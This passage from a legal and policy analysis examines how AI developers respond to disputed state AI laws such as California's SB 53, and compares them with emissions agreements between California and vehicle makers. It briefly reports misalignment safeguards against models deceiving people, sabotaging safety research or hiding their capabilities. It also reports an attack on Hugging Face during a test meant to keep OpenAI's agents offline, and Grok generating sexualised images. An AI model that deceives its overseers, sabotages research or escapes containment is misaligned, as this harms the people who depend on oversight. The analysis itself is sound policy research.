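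Supporters of state authority reply that there is no national rule to defer to. If a court or Congress removed the state laws today, only general law and their own promises would constrain large developers. The states have also run useful experiments, in which the harshest bills failed and the modest ones passed. CSIS argues that Congress should learn from the results instead of treating them as an obstacle. Support for modest laws is fairly broad. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the House draft would turn today's minimum for state AI laws into "a federal ceiling", according to Roll Call.

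Another risk is that a federal regulator loses interest. Treasury exempted every domestic company from the Corporate Transparency Act with one rule. If Congress displaced the state AI laws and a later administration removed the federal frontier safety duty in a similar way, no government in the country would be enforcing one. The House draft partly guards against this by letting state attorneys general enforce the federal standards, but they could not enforce a duty that a federal agency had lawfully removed.

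The states have the stronger argument while Congress has passed nothing. Once Congress passes a law, the case for a national rule becomes much better, at least for testing and for decisions to block a model. The administration showed that it wants some say over releases when it used export controls in June 2026 to restrict two Anthropic models. It is harder to see why only one government should be allowed to ask developers to publish their plans and protect their staff.

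### Where SB 53 stands

California's SB 53 is in force, and no court had suspended it by early December 2026, but the federal government disputes in principle that a state should regulate frontier developers. This is a mild form of contested authority. The period of uncertainty began with Trump's order and has no fixed end, because that depends on an appeal, a statute or both. New York's authority is already in doubt, though its requirements have not yet taken effect.

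A developer that ignores SB 53 now has none of the protection that small companies had in December 2024, when an injunction covered them and FinCEN promised leniency. If the law survives, California can seek penalties for any violation since 1 January 2026. The chance of later punishment (g) is therefore close to one. The chance that the courts uphold most of the law (q) looks well above one half.

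California's penalty is a weak deterrent. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, and a far smaller share for the biggest companies, unless courts count many separate violations. Even if California's authority were certain, the expected fine would be less than the cost of delaying an important model by a week to finish its safety tests, so legal doubt cannot weaken the deterrent much. Developers that keep to their frameworks are mostly responding to other risks, including lawsuits under general law, staff departures, wary customers and the prospect of a harsher federal statute.

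## What AI developers have done during the dispute

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its fines are small for the companies it covers, so the fairest way to judge what frontier developers have done since then is to compare it with what they did when they were bound only by their own promises.

### Voluntary pledges before the law

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised the White House that they would test their models before release and protect the model weights, among other things. Nine more signed later. In a 2025 study, Jennifer Wang and three colleagues looked for public evidence that the 16 companies had kept these promises. The companies scored just over 50% on average, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting weights, but the study didn't count undisclosed security measures, so their actual record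 may be better.

At the May 2024 Seoul summit, the main developers also promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. Google already had one, and Meta published its own a week before the deadline. xAI had only a draft by the deadline and promised a final version within three months, but took six. The baseline is therefore that a developer publishes a framework, sometimes late, and can show that it has kept about half of its more specific promises.

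### One document for the law and another for the company

Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The company published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, eight days after President Trump ordered his officials to fight state AI laws. The framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI systems, and loss of control. It also describes how the company grades its models' abilities and protects their weights.

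Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023 that covers much the same subjects as its legal framework, but it kept the two documents separate. The company says the policy will remain voluntary and reflect its view of best practice, even where that differs from what the law requires.

OpenAI made the same division on 28 May 2026 with a new document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it names as its framework under SB 53. Its older Preparedness Framework remains in place, and OpenAI (2026) calls it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law.

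SB 53 gives large AI developers a reason to keep a voluntary policy separate from the framework the law requires them to publish. California can fine a developer for departing from that framework or for making misleading statements about compliance. Each specific promise in the framework therefore adds legal risk, so the company's lawyers will want to include only what the company is sure to do. Promises in a voluntary policy carry much less legal risk, although general consumer law may still apply.

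The legal document is also slower to change. OpenAI's legal department oversees revisions, and material ones go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary. The company must then publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI can revise the Preparedness Framework much more freely. In April 2025 it added a clause that lets it relax the framework's requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. A company that wants to keep that freedom has good reason to keep the policy outside the statute.

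Splitting the documents can improve safety, because a company can set ambitious goals without being fined for missing one. It also lets a company reduce the binding document to the legal minimum, and parts of OpenAI's framework are hard to breach. OpenAI sorts models into three tiers for cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control. In the top cyber tier, for example, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. But the section on mitigations does not list the safeguards that each tier triggers. OpenAI promises to "tailor" its measures to a model's capability, and it decides whether a model has reached a threshold by a "holistic judgment". Its firmest commitment is not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels, and it decides what is acceptable.

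OpenAI's framework is also the company's public summary for the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI, so it covers harmful manipulation, which is not among the risks SB 53 lists. If an American court struck down SB 53, OpenAI would still need most of the document in Europe and would save almost nothing by withdrawing it. Some companies that report on conflict minerals are in a similar position, because EU rules now cover the same minerals.

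One objection to treating these documents as compliance is that SB 53 required little that the companies were not already doing. Anthropic largely concedes this, saying that much of its framework grew out of practices it had followed for years and that the law formalises what responsible developers already do. In the compliance calculation, the saving from ignoring the duty (c) was close to zero, so a company would publish a framework even if it thought the courts would probably strike the law down.

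The objection is right about publication, but the law also introduced deadlines for reporting incidents and the risk of a fine for departing from one's own framework. Anthropic also argues that the law matters most later, because it prevents companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition grows. That effect would show only when a company wanted to weaken its framework, or when following it became expensive. The documents are therefore weak evidence of how developers behave when a state's authority is in doubt. Cases in which a duty burdened a company are better evidence.

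### xAI sues three states

Elon Musk's xAI has sued three states over their AI laws, none of which is SB 53.

| Law | xAI sued | Law due to take effect | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, disclosure of training data | 29 December 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Judge refused to block the law, and xAI appealed |
| Colorado, discrimination by AI systems | 9 April 2026 | 30 June 2026 | State agreed not to enforce, and legislators replaced the law |
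| Minnesota, "nudified" images | 27 July 2026 | 1 August 2026 | Trial judge refused to block the law, but an appeals court did so |

In California, xAI objected mainly that the state's training data law would cost it its trade secrets. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

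Colorado's AI Act had weak political support before xAI sued. The 2024 law required companies to take reasonable care that AI systems used in decisions such as hiring, lending and housing did not discriminate. Legislators had already postponed it. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) note in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that Governor Jared Polis and Attorney General Philip Weiser, the official who would have to enforce the law, had both expressed reservations.

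xAI brought six constitutional claims, and the Justice Department joined its side on 24 April. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* shows how the government got in. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the United States a right to enter an equal protection case that the attorney general certifies as important. This may be one reason why the government relied on equal protection and left the claim about interstate commerce to xAI, although Trump's December order had named interstate commerce as a ground for challenging state AI laws. Besides objecting to the law's exemption for diversity programmes, the government argued that companies afraid of liability would adjust their systems to even out results between races and sexes, and would have to discriminate to do so.

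Colorado and the other parties asked the court to pause the case on the day the federal government joined it, and a magistrate judge agreed on 27 April. Under the order, Weiser may not investigate or bring a case over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI doesn't have to make that request until 28 days after Colorado finishes the rules that implement the law. The order also covers any replacement law that legislators passed in the same session.

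This is a standstill agreement with the force of a court order, and its terms are generous to xAI. Crypto.com had to stop offering sports contracts in Nevada in return for its standstill, but xAI gave up only an early ruling. The chance that xAI will later be punished for conduct during the period the order covers (g) is also zero, however the case ends. Under an ordinary preliminary injunction, a company that ignores a law may worry that the state will punish it if the injunction is overturned. The order should also bind Weiser's successor, who takes office in January 2027, whereas a new official could withdraw an informal promise.

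xAI's competitors seem to have benefited too. Cooper and colleagues describe the deal as a promise not to enforce the Act against xAI, but the order's wording does not limit it to any company. According to Lowenstein Sandler, Weiser also confirmed that he would not enforce the original law over the summer.

On 14 May Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the new law drops the duty of reasonable care and the annual impact assessments but keeps duties to disclose and to keep records. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. xAI's lawsuit could still delay the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

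The April order also covers the replacement law, which may therefore take effect with a duty that nobody can enforce. By mid-November the docket showed no request for an injunction, so a ruling before January looked unlikely. Without a ruling by then, xAI, at least, could ignore the law in its first weeks without risking a state penalty for that period.

The lawsuit probably did not cause the repeal, although the legislature acted only five weeks after xAI sued. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* attributes the new law to several years of negotiation between consumer groups and companies worried about its cost. The threat of a loss in court may have pushed the two sides to agree, but the legislature had already delayed the Act once and needed little pressure to act.

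Companies that waited to comply benefited. In late April the law firm Proskauer told employers to prepare as though the Act would take effect on 30 June, while watching the lawsuit. This was sound advice then, because nothing yet protected most employers. But employers that had paid for a first impact assessment by mid-May had spent money on work that no law would ever require, while those that put off the expense until June lost nothing, as option-value theory predicts.

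xAI claims that a Minnesota law restricts free speech, including some images made with the consent of the people shown. Minnesota defended the law, which bars companies from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not visible in the original photo. Legislators passed it 197 to 1, and the governor signed it on 7 May. Civil penalties run up to $500,000 and victims can sue for damages, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

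xAI waited almost three months to challenge Minnesota's AI "nudify" law in court, then asked for an emergency order two days after suing. Judge Donovan Frank refused on 31 July, writing that the delay "suggests that harm is not immediate" (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026). On 4 September he also refused a preliminary injunction, again mainly because of the delay. He did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). On 9 September he refused to suspend the law during the appeal (Miller, 2026, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*).

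The state's lawyers drew a damaging comparison with Minnesota's ban on prediction markets, which passed in the same session and had the same starting date. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) points out that opponents of that ban had filed three lawsuits by 3 June, early enough for a judge to rule before August.

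xAI did change its product. Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*, reports that the company said it had disabled nudification for users in the state and put local restrictions on Grok Imagine, its image generator. It also said it was moderating image-editing requests from Minnesota over 10% more. These are the company's own figures, from a lawsuit in which it wanted to show that the law was a burden.

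The changes then weakened xAI's case for an injunction. To win one, a company must show harm that money cannot repair, and the state argued that xAI's losses were minor because it could adjust its tool. Frank took the changes into account when he refused the injunction. A company that can comply cheaply, and does so, gives a judge less reason to protect it. Companies that win injunctions will therefore tend to be those for which compliance is expensive, which is another reason to doubt that firms' conduct under an injunction is typical.

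On 2 October the Eighth Circuit appeals court granted xAI the injunction. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) carries a Reuters report that the law was on hold. The one-sentence order gave no reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether the judges doubted the law or only thought that Frank had given the delay too much weight. xAI had asked for protection for itself, and since *Trump v. CASA* other makers of image tools would be unwise to assume that the order covers them.

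xAI's acceptable-use policy already prohibited users from nudifying real people. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes an estimate that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days after a new editing feature appeared, about 23,000 of which seemed to show children. In January 2026 the company promised to block such edits wherever they were illegal (Ortutay, 2026). Because that promise depended on local law, suspending a state's ban could also remove the company's reason for blocking the edits there.

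xAI also faces lawsuits that do not depend on Minnesota's ban. Children and parents have sued it over images made with Grok, and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from these and other claims, according to the state's brief. The lawsuits make it more expensive for xAI to restore what it removed.

### A complaint that OpenAI broke its own rules

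In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaching SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards required by OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Under the framework, a model that reaches "high" cybersecurity risk needs special safeguards against misalignment, to keep it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as high risk.

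OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it admitted that the wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune. OpenAI interprets the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when a model combines high cyber risk with the ability to work autonomously over long periods. It had explained this in the safety report published with the model, and it told Fortune it was confident that it complied with SB 53.

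OpenAI may be right about what it meant by the standard. Enforcement is still difficult for California because OpenAI wrote the standard, judged whether its own model met it, and clarified it in the report that accompanied the release. To win a fine of up to $1 million, the attorney general would have to persuade a court to read an unclear text in a way that OpenAI rejects. California is not known to have acted on the complaint.

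A similar complaint would be even harder today. OpenAI now names the Frontier Governance Framework as the document SB 53 requires it to follow, and that framework has no rule linking high cyber capability to particular safeguards against misalignment. The Midas Project could still make the separate claim that OpenAI had misled the public about its voluntary policy.

State officials have shown more interest in other laws. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 took place during a test that was supposed to keep OpenAI's agents off the internet. On 4 August a group of state attorneys general wrote in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that the company's "inability or unwillingness to ensure the safety of its products" endangered their states, and that they intended to take "decisive action". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then opened an investigation. Shopifreaks'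 *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a POLITICO report, lists the laws he said he was watching across the industry: consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights.

Bonta's lawsuit of November 2026 was brought under unfair competition and nuisance law and does not appear to rely on SB 53. That law would have been a poor fit because the attack had not met its threshold for an incident report. General laws are also better suited to a period when authority is unsettled, since neither Trump's order nor the preemption clause in the House draft directly threatens them.

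### Obeying Washington without a clear legal duty

Developers have been quicker to obey the federal government than California, even where federal authority was less clear. In early June 2026, Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. Participation was voluntary, and the order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners and Claude Fable 5, a similar model with added safeguards, for wider use. Three days later it suspended access because of a government demand that cited national security, according to Faegre Drinker. The Commerce Department had used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Access resumed on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis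 in the legal publication Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

It is unclear how far export law lets the government take a model away from American customers, but that uncertainty gives a company little reason to resist. If withdrawing the two models for 19 days cost Anthropic $200 million, and the courts had only a 30% chance of upholding the demand, obeying would still be cheaper on average than defying it as long as the penalty exceeded about $670 million. This assumes that the government would notice any defiance and punish it whenever it won in court. For a large developer, a conflict with Washington could cost far more than that in lost contracts and blocked sales abroad. Deliberately breaching export controls can also carry up to 20 years in prison, so the executives who make the decision would be personally at risk, as Kalshi's founders are in Utah.

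The legal calculation cannot explain OpenAI's decision, because a request creates no duty and carries no penalty. OpenAI must have acted to avoid the other losses (R). The government that made the request could have used the same export controls against OpenAI, was also a customer, and would probably write any federal AI law. Delaying part of a release by a few weeks is a small sacrifice for its goodwill. A firm may therefore comply with an authority that has no legal basis if that authority can hurt it in other ways.

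California has less leverage. Its statute is valid, but the state cannot stop a release, and its main penalty is a fine imposed years later. Anthropic suspended its newest models within three days of launch because of a federal demand, while OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex based on its own reading of an ambiguous safeguard. The cases differ, since OpenAI denied that any duty existed and nobody in government had told it to stop. Still, they suggest that developers respond more to how quickly an authority can act than to how secure its legal position is.

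### What developers asked legislators for

Developers disagree about state law more than their published frameworks suggest. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly opposed the ten-year ban on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in 2025. Anthropic also wants a federal law that would require the largest developers to publish frameworks and protect whistleblowers. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

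The campaign group Leading the Future favours a single national rule and spent money against a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. It started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

OpenAI has changed its position on state laws. In March 2025 it asked the White House to shield developers from them in return for the developers' voluntary cooperation with the federal government. By June 2026 it wanted Congress to build on them. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes a national framework based on what the states agree on, and a stronger role for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, notes that the proposal would write the main ideas of SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law into federal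 law. OpenAI published the blueprint the day after Trump's June order, in the week that its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders.

OpenAI uses the term "reverse federalism" for an approach in which states legislate first and Congress copies them. In July, Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, praised the three state laws for moving the country towards a common baseline. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI went further and said that California's rules should require more than reporting, according to Fortune (2026).

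The change may be partly sincere, but it is certainly also convenient. A federal law modelled on SB 53 would change little for OpenAI, which already does what SB 53 requires. If the law also displaced state rules, it would protect the company from harsher ones, such as Illinois's independent audits or whatever states pass after the next incident. Competitors would also face heavier duties. OpenAI would be accepting stricter rules in exchange for clarity, as Baker and Raskolnikov's work would lead one to expect.

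xAI has mostly made its case in court. Musk is not opposed to state regulation in general, since in 2024 he supported the stricter California safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. xAI's lawsuits concern laws that would expose its training data, restrict what its image tool can produce or, as it sees the Colorado Act, dictate how its models treat race. A law that asks for a safety framework threatens none of those things, which may be why the company that has sued most often has left SB 53 alone.

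### How well the theory fits

Deterrence explains the clearest cases of compliance. With no injunction to protect it, xAI restricted Grok in Minnesota while it was suing. Minnesota's threatened penalty was far larger than California's. If a court counted each image as a separate violation, 2,000 images could cost xAI $1 billion. Prudential did the same in 1945, when it paid Indiana's premium tax and then sued for a refund. Both companies could comply without losing much while the courts decided, and both faced heavy losses if they refused and then lost in court.

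In Calfee and Craswell's model of uncertain standards, firms over-comply only if a slight breach carries a large penalty. SB 53's fines are small, so a developer can be expected to read the law's vague duties narrowly. OpenAI's narrow reading also fits the theory fairly well, but a company that honestly believed its interpretation would have done the same.

The evidence for a social licence is weaker. Anthropic and OpenAI publish frameworks that reporters, customers and employees can check, which is consistent with public pressure, but publishing burdens them so little that they would probably do it anyway. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex concerned OpenAI's internal safeguards, which outsiders cannot easily inspect, just as they could not easily compare the banks' loan terms after 2004.

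Sunk costs have so far had little effect on whether AI developers keep complying. A developer can rewrite a framework quickly and can restrict users in one state by changing a software setting. Once it thinks the law no longer applies, it has little reason to keep complying with such duties, apart from the embarrassment of being seen to stop. Illinois will provide a better test of whether sunk costs matter, because developers there will have to hire auditors and build procedures around them.

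This evidence comes from a few companies, one of which brought all three lawsuits. No court has yet put SB 53 in doubt, so nobody has seen what a developer does when a safety duty it has been following loses its legal force. The closest case is Grok in Minnesota. xAI has had an injunction since 2 October, Grok's restrictions would take little effort to remove, and people could compare how the tool behaves in Minneapolis and in Chicago.

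## Duties written into agreements: trucks, cars and tobacco

A regulator that expects a dispute over its powers can ask firms to promise, in a contract, to meet its standards whatever the courts decide. If the rule is overturned, the regulator can still sue the firms for breaking the contract. California obtained such promises from car makers in 2019 and from truck makers in 2023. Most American states obtained similar promises from cigarette companies in 1998, and the companies still keep them. AI developers' voluntary frameworks are weaker because each company wrote its own and no regulator signed them.

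### The bargain with the truck makers

Once the EPA grants California a waiver for its vehicle standards, other states may adopt them. Between 2021 and 2023 CARB, the state's air regulator, adopted three sets of rules for heavy trucks, according to *Daimler Truck North America LLC v. CA Air Resources Board* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025). One made manufacturers sell a growing share of zero-emission trucks. Another cut the limit on nitrogen oxides, which cause smog, to a quarter of its old level. The third required every new medium or heavy truck to be zero-emission from model year 2036.

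Truck makers thought the limits were too strict and the deadlines too short. Their trade association sued CARB in 2022 for giving less than four years' notice, then dropped the suit once the EPA began reviewing the waiver. CARB feared that more lawsuits would delay its plans for cleaner air. In July 2023, after nine months of talks, it announced the Clean Truck Partnership with the association and ten manufacturers.

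CARB promised to align its nitrogen oxide limits with the EPA's from 2027, to give at least four years' notice of new requirements, and then to leave them unchanged for at least three years. Its staff would also propose letting companies sell more engines that met only the old limit. Under one option, these engines could make up as much as 45% of a company's diesel sales in California in 2024 if it offset the extra pollution with credits. The next 1% of sales needed four times as many credits, and any sales beyond that broke the rule. The allowance fell to 10% by 2026.

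In return, the manufacturers promised to meet the listed rules in California "irrespective of the outcome of any litigation challenging the waivers" or "of CARB's overall authority to implement those regulations". Those rules included the 2036 requirement, for which CARB had not yet requested a waiver. The manufacturers also promised not to challenge the rules or the waivers, or to support anyone else's request for a stay. The agreement set no penalty for breaking these promises.

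The companies welcomed the deal. In a statement published by CARB, the technology chief of PACCAR, which makes Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks, said the deal "provides regulatory certainty".

### Congress revokes the waivers

In early 2025 the EPA sent Congress the waivers for the first two sets of truck rules and for California's newest car rules. The Congressional Review Act lets Congress cancel a recent agency rule by a simple majority in each house. GAO, Congress's auditor, had concluded in 2023 that a similar waiver was an order, not a rule, which would put it outside the Act. It repeated that view in 2025. Congress cancelled the three waivers anyway, and President Trump signed the resolutions on 12 June 2025.

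Under the Act, a cancelled rule counts as never having taken effect, and the agency may not issue a similar one unless Congress passes a new law. If the resolutions are valid, a later administration cannot restore the waivers on its own.

California and ten other states sued within hours. Governor Newsom told state agencies to list the manufacturers that kept complying and to favour them in purchasing and incentive programmes. CARB had told manufacturers in May that it would continue to enforce its rules.

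The truck makers argued that the promise did not cover what had happened. Daimler Truck North America (2025) wrote that the agreement would have bound it if litigation had invalidated the rules, but not when Congress and the president invalidated them. The trade journal CCJ's *Clean Truck deal architect says emissions pact with OEMs 'going forward'* identifies the word "litigation" as the main point of dispute.

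California has the better reading of the text. The clause reads "or of CARB's overall authority", and the second "of" suggests that the companies promised to comply whether or not CARB had authority, no matter how it lost it. Overdrive's *Top truck makers sue CARB/California over enforcement of Clean Truck Partnership* (2025) quotes the companies' version of the clause, which omits that "of". No court has ruled on this.

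On 7 August 2025 the Justice Department told Daimler, Volvo and International (formerly Navistar) in letters that the agreement was unlawful and that they must "immediately cease and desist" from complying with it. The department threatened no penalty in the letters. Three days later those companies and PACCAR sent undertakings to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law and had been investigating the deal. The companies declared the agreement unenforceable and promised to make their own decisions about which trucks to sell. On 11 August the four sued CARB, and the next day the FTC closed its investigation.

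According to *California Under Fire Over Clean Truck Partnership* (Lockridge, 2025), the truck makers' complaint described two governments "openly hostile to one another", each with a hammer. The description was fair, but the two threats were not equally strong. A company risked a penalty of up to $48,788 for each truck it sold in California without CARB's certificate. Daimler estimated that certification would cost it at least $3.6 million internally for model year 2026, which is about what the maximum penalties on 74 trucks would have cost. California and the states that follow its rules account for about a quarter of new heavy trucks. Selling uncertified trucks made no sense while CARB demanded certificates, and the companies were still preparing their applications when they sued.

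CARB removed most of that pressure on 25 August, when it notified manufacturers that it would accept trucks that met only the federal standards. It reserved the right to enforce its own rules later if a court found the resolutions invalid. The notice kept trucks on sale, but it also let the companies sell them legally without the agreement.

### The contract suit and the injunction

On 27 October the state sued the four companies in a California court for breach of contract. In its *Complaint—Contract* (2025), CARB asks first for specific performance, an order that makes a party do what it promised instead of paying damages. CARB argued that money could not make up for the lost emission cuts.

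Four days later Judge Dena Coggins, a federal trial judge appointed by President Biden, ruled on the companies' request for an injunction. She refused to block the rules themselves, because CARB was letting companies sell trucks that met federal standards. The companies could still be penalized later, but she thought that risk too speculative. A court would first have to find the resolutions invalid, restore the waivers and apply its ruling to trucks already sold, and CARB would then have to choose to seek penalties.

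Coggins did block the agreement. California had argued that it was not hurting the companies, since they had announced they would not follow it. She wrote that this argument might have worked, but that it was unconvincing after the state's contract suit. In that suit, the state was asking a court to make the companies meet CARB's standards, including the 2036 requirement, for which CARB had never had a waiver. She called the suit, at least in part, "clearly an attempt to enforce preempted standards". The Clean Air Act forbids states from attempting to enforce such standards without a waiver, and in her view a contract suit could be such an attempt.

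Her reasoning did not depend on whether Congress had validly revoked the other waivers. She could easily avoid that question because CARB had promised in April, in a different lawsuit, not to enforce the 2036 requirement without a waiver.

The ruling is preliminary. Coggins found only that there are "serious questions" about whether federal law displaces the agreement, which is a lower standard than finding that the companies will probably win. If California had left out the 2036 requirement, she would have needed another ground for her ruling and would probably have had to consider whether Congress's resolutions were valid.

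Until California sued, the agreement stood but the companies openly ignored it. Suing led to the loss of the agreement and to an injunction that also bars the state from seeking specific performance in the California court. The state may still have its fallback claims there, for the cost of the rulemakings and workshops it had undertaken and for release from its own promises, but neither would lead to cleaner trucks.

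The injunction was still in place in late 2026. In April the companies and the federal government asked for a final judgment, and in June California filed its own request, but Climate Litigation Database's *Daimler Truck North America LLC v. California Air Resources Board* lists no ruling on either. According to Law360's *Daimler Truck North America LLC et al v. CA Air Resources Board et al*, California now argues that Congress's resolutions were unlawful and that the state's truck rules should take effect. A second challenge to the agreement had moved to the same court from Illinois, and the United States (2026) filed its complaint in that case in July.

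California has done better in defending its other waivers. In June 2026 the EPA relabelled four more waivers, for cars and small off-road engines, as rules and sent them to Congress. In July, while California was challenging the first four, the EPA added two more, for ships in port and harbour craft. On 2 September a federal judge in Washington, who called the EPA's conduct "gamesmanship", ordered the agency to withdraw or correct the relabelling and give it no effect, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Preliminary Injunction in Lawsuit Challenging Trump Administration’s Attack* (2026).

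That order does not restore the truck waivers. It stopped an agency before Congress had voted, whereas the truck waivers were overturned by resolutions that the president had signed. California would also have to get past the Congressional Review Act's bar on courts reviewing actions taken under it. But the September ruling supports the state's central argument that a waiver is not a rule, so the companies cannot be certain that the truck waivers will stay overturned.

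### The case against such agreements, and California's answer

The FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission Regarding The Clean Truck Partnership Investigation* (2025) makes the fullest case against the deal. Four companies that sell about 99% of the country's heavy trucks had signed the same agreement, which capped sales of some engines. Competitors who agree with each other to sell less normally break antitrust law. They have a defence if they are carrying out a state's clear policy under its supervision, or petitioning the government together. The FTC doubted that either defence would cover a promise to obey rules the state had no power to impose.

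FTC staff called the clause the "Dead Hand Provision" because it would stay in force after the authority behind it had ended. The commission also objected that one manufacturer might try to enforce the limits against another, and that California's voters could not easily change a policy fixed in a contract.

The companies added that CARB had broken the agreement by changing its rules on credits without consulting them, according to CCJ's *OEMs file lawsuit over 'backdoor' enforcement of banned CARB regs*. CARB had also proposed to drop the rule that made trucking fleets buy zero-emission trucks, so manufacturers would have had to sell trucks that no one was required to buy. The Justice Department argued that the companies had signed under threat of the rules in dispute.

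California replied that it had a valid contract and had done what it promised. It published a list of its commitments and the dates it had met them. It also pointed the court to the EPA's own voluntary agreements, including one with fireplace makers, apparently to show that a government can make agreements with industry without regulating it. Guillermo Ortiz of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, said the companies had helped to write the deal "to secure regulatory certainty" and were now destroying it.

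Both sides can draw on earlier Supreme Court decisions. In *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), the Court let passengers sue an airline for breaking its own promises, although federal law bars states from regulating air fares and services. It reasoned that enforcing a company's promise does not impose state policy on the company. But in *American Trucking Associations v. City of Los Angeles* (2013), the Court held that federal law displaced terms in a port's contracts with trucking firms, because the port backed those terms with criminal penalties and was therefore acting as a regulator. CARB's agreement carried no criminal penalty, but CARB was the regulator, and the agreement consisted largely of its own rules.

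The FTC's best objection is to the form of the deal. California could have avoided that objection by signing separately with each company. The FTC's complaint about accountability is weaker, because any long contract binds later governments and the FTC conceded that California could in theory fix the problem.

The promise had also exposed the firms to lawsuits before Congress acted. A business group sued all the signatories in December 2024, arguing that the agreement enforced displaced standards. Nebraska also sued the manufacturers, and dropped the case when they recognised the agreement as void, according to the Nebraska Attorney General's *Attorney General Hilgers Announces Victory in Challenge to Illegal “Clean Truck Partnership”*. A firm that voluntarily keeps complying with a suspended rule seldom faces such suits.

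The four companies have now promised the FTC never to sign another agreement with a state that binds them to supply or emission limits the state lacks authority to impose. They must confirm this every year for seven years. Daimler's letter still allows it to apply for California certificates voluntarily, so it may do what CARB wants as long as it does not promise CARB to do so.

### Four car makers in 2019

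California's agreement with car makers dates from an earlier waiver dispute, in July 2019, when the first Trump administration was preparing to weaken federal limits on greenhouse gases from cars and to withdraw the waiver that let California set stricter ones. Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW, which together sold about 30% of new cars in the US, agreed with CARB to cut their new cars' emissions by about 3.7% a year until model year 2026. The existing federal rule required cuts of nearly 5% a year, and the rule that replaced it in 2020 required 1.5%.

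The administration withdrew the waiver that September. Federal lawyers warned CARB that the deal appeared to break federal law, and the Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation into the four companies, which it closed in February 2020 without taking action. In August 2020, with the waiver still withdrawn, the four companies and Volvo Cars each signed a separate binding agreement. When the EPA restored the waiver in March 2022, none of the five had pulled out.

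In October 2019 General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler, which were outside the agreement, joined the litigation in support of the federal government, arguing for one national standard. California responded by announcing it would stop buying their cars for its state fleet. General Motors left the litigation in November 2020, less than three weeks after the presidential election, and the other two left in February 2021. Stellantis, the successor to Fiat Chrysler, reached its own agreement with CARB in 2024.

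The carmakers that did not sign seem to have been betting on who would control the federal government, and they changed sides when control changed. The five signatories had less reason to worry about the election because they had terms they could accept whoever won. Their agreement was looser than California's own rule and counted cars sold nationwide, so a company could plan one range for the whole country. The truck agreement covered only sales in California and included zero-emission quotas that companies could meet only by finding buyers there.

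The car agreement was never legally tested. No signatory broke it, California never sued to enforce it, and no court ruled on whether federal law displaced it. The period without a waiver was also short, and it ended just as the emission cuts were starting to accumulate. The EPA had withdrawn the car waiver by its own decision, so a new administration could restore it. Truck makers in 2025 could not expect that, so they had less reason to stay on good terms with CARB.

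### Cigarette advertising after 1998

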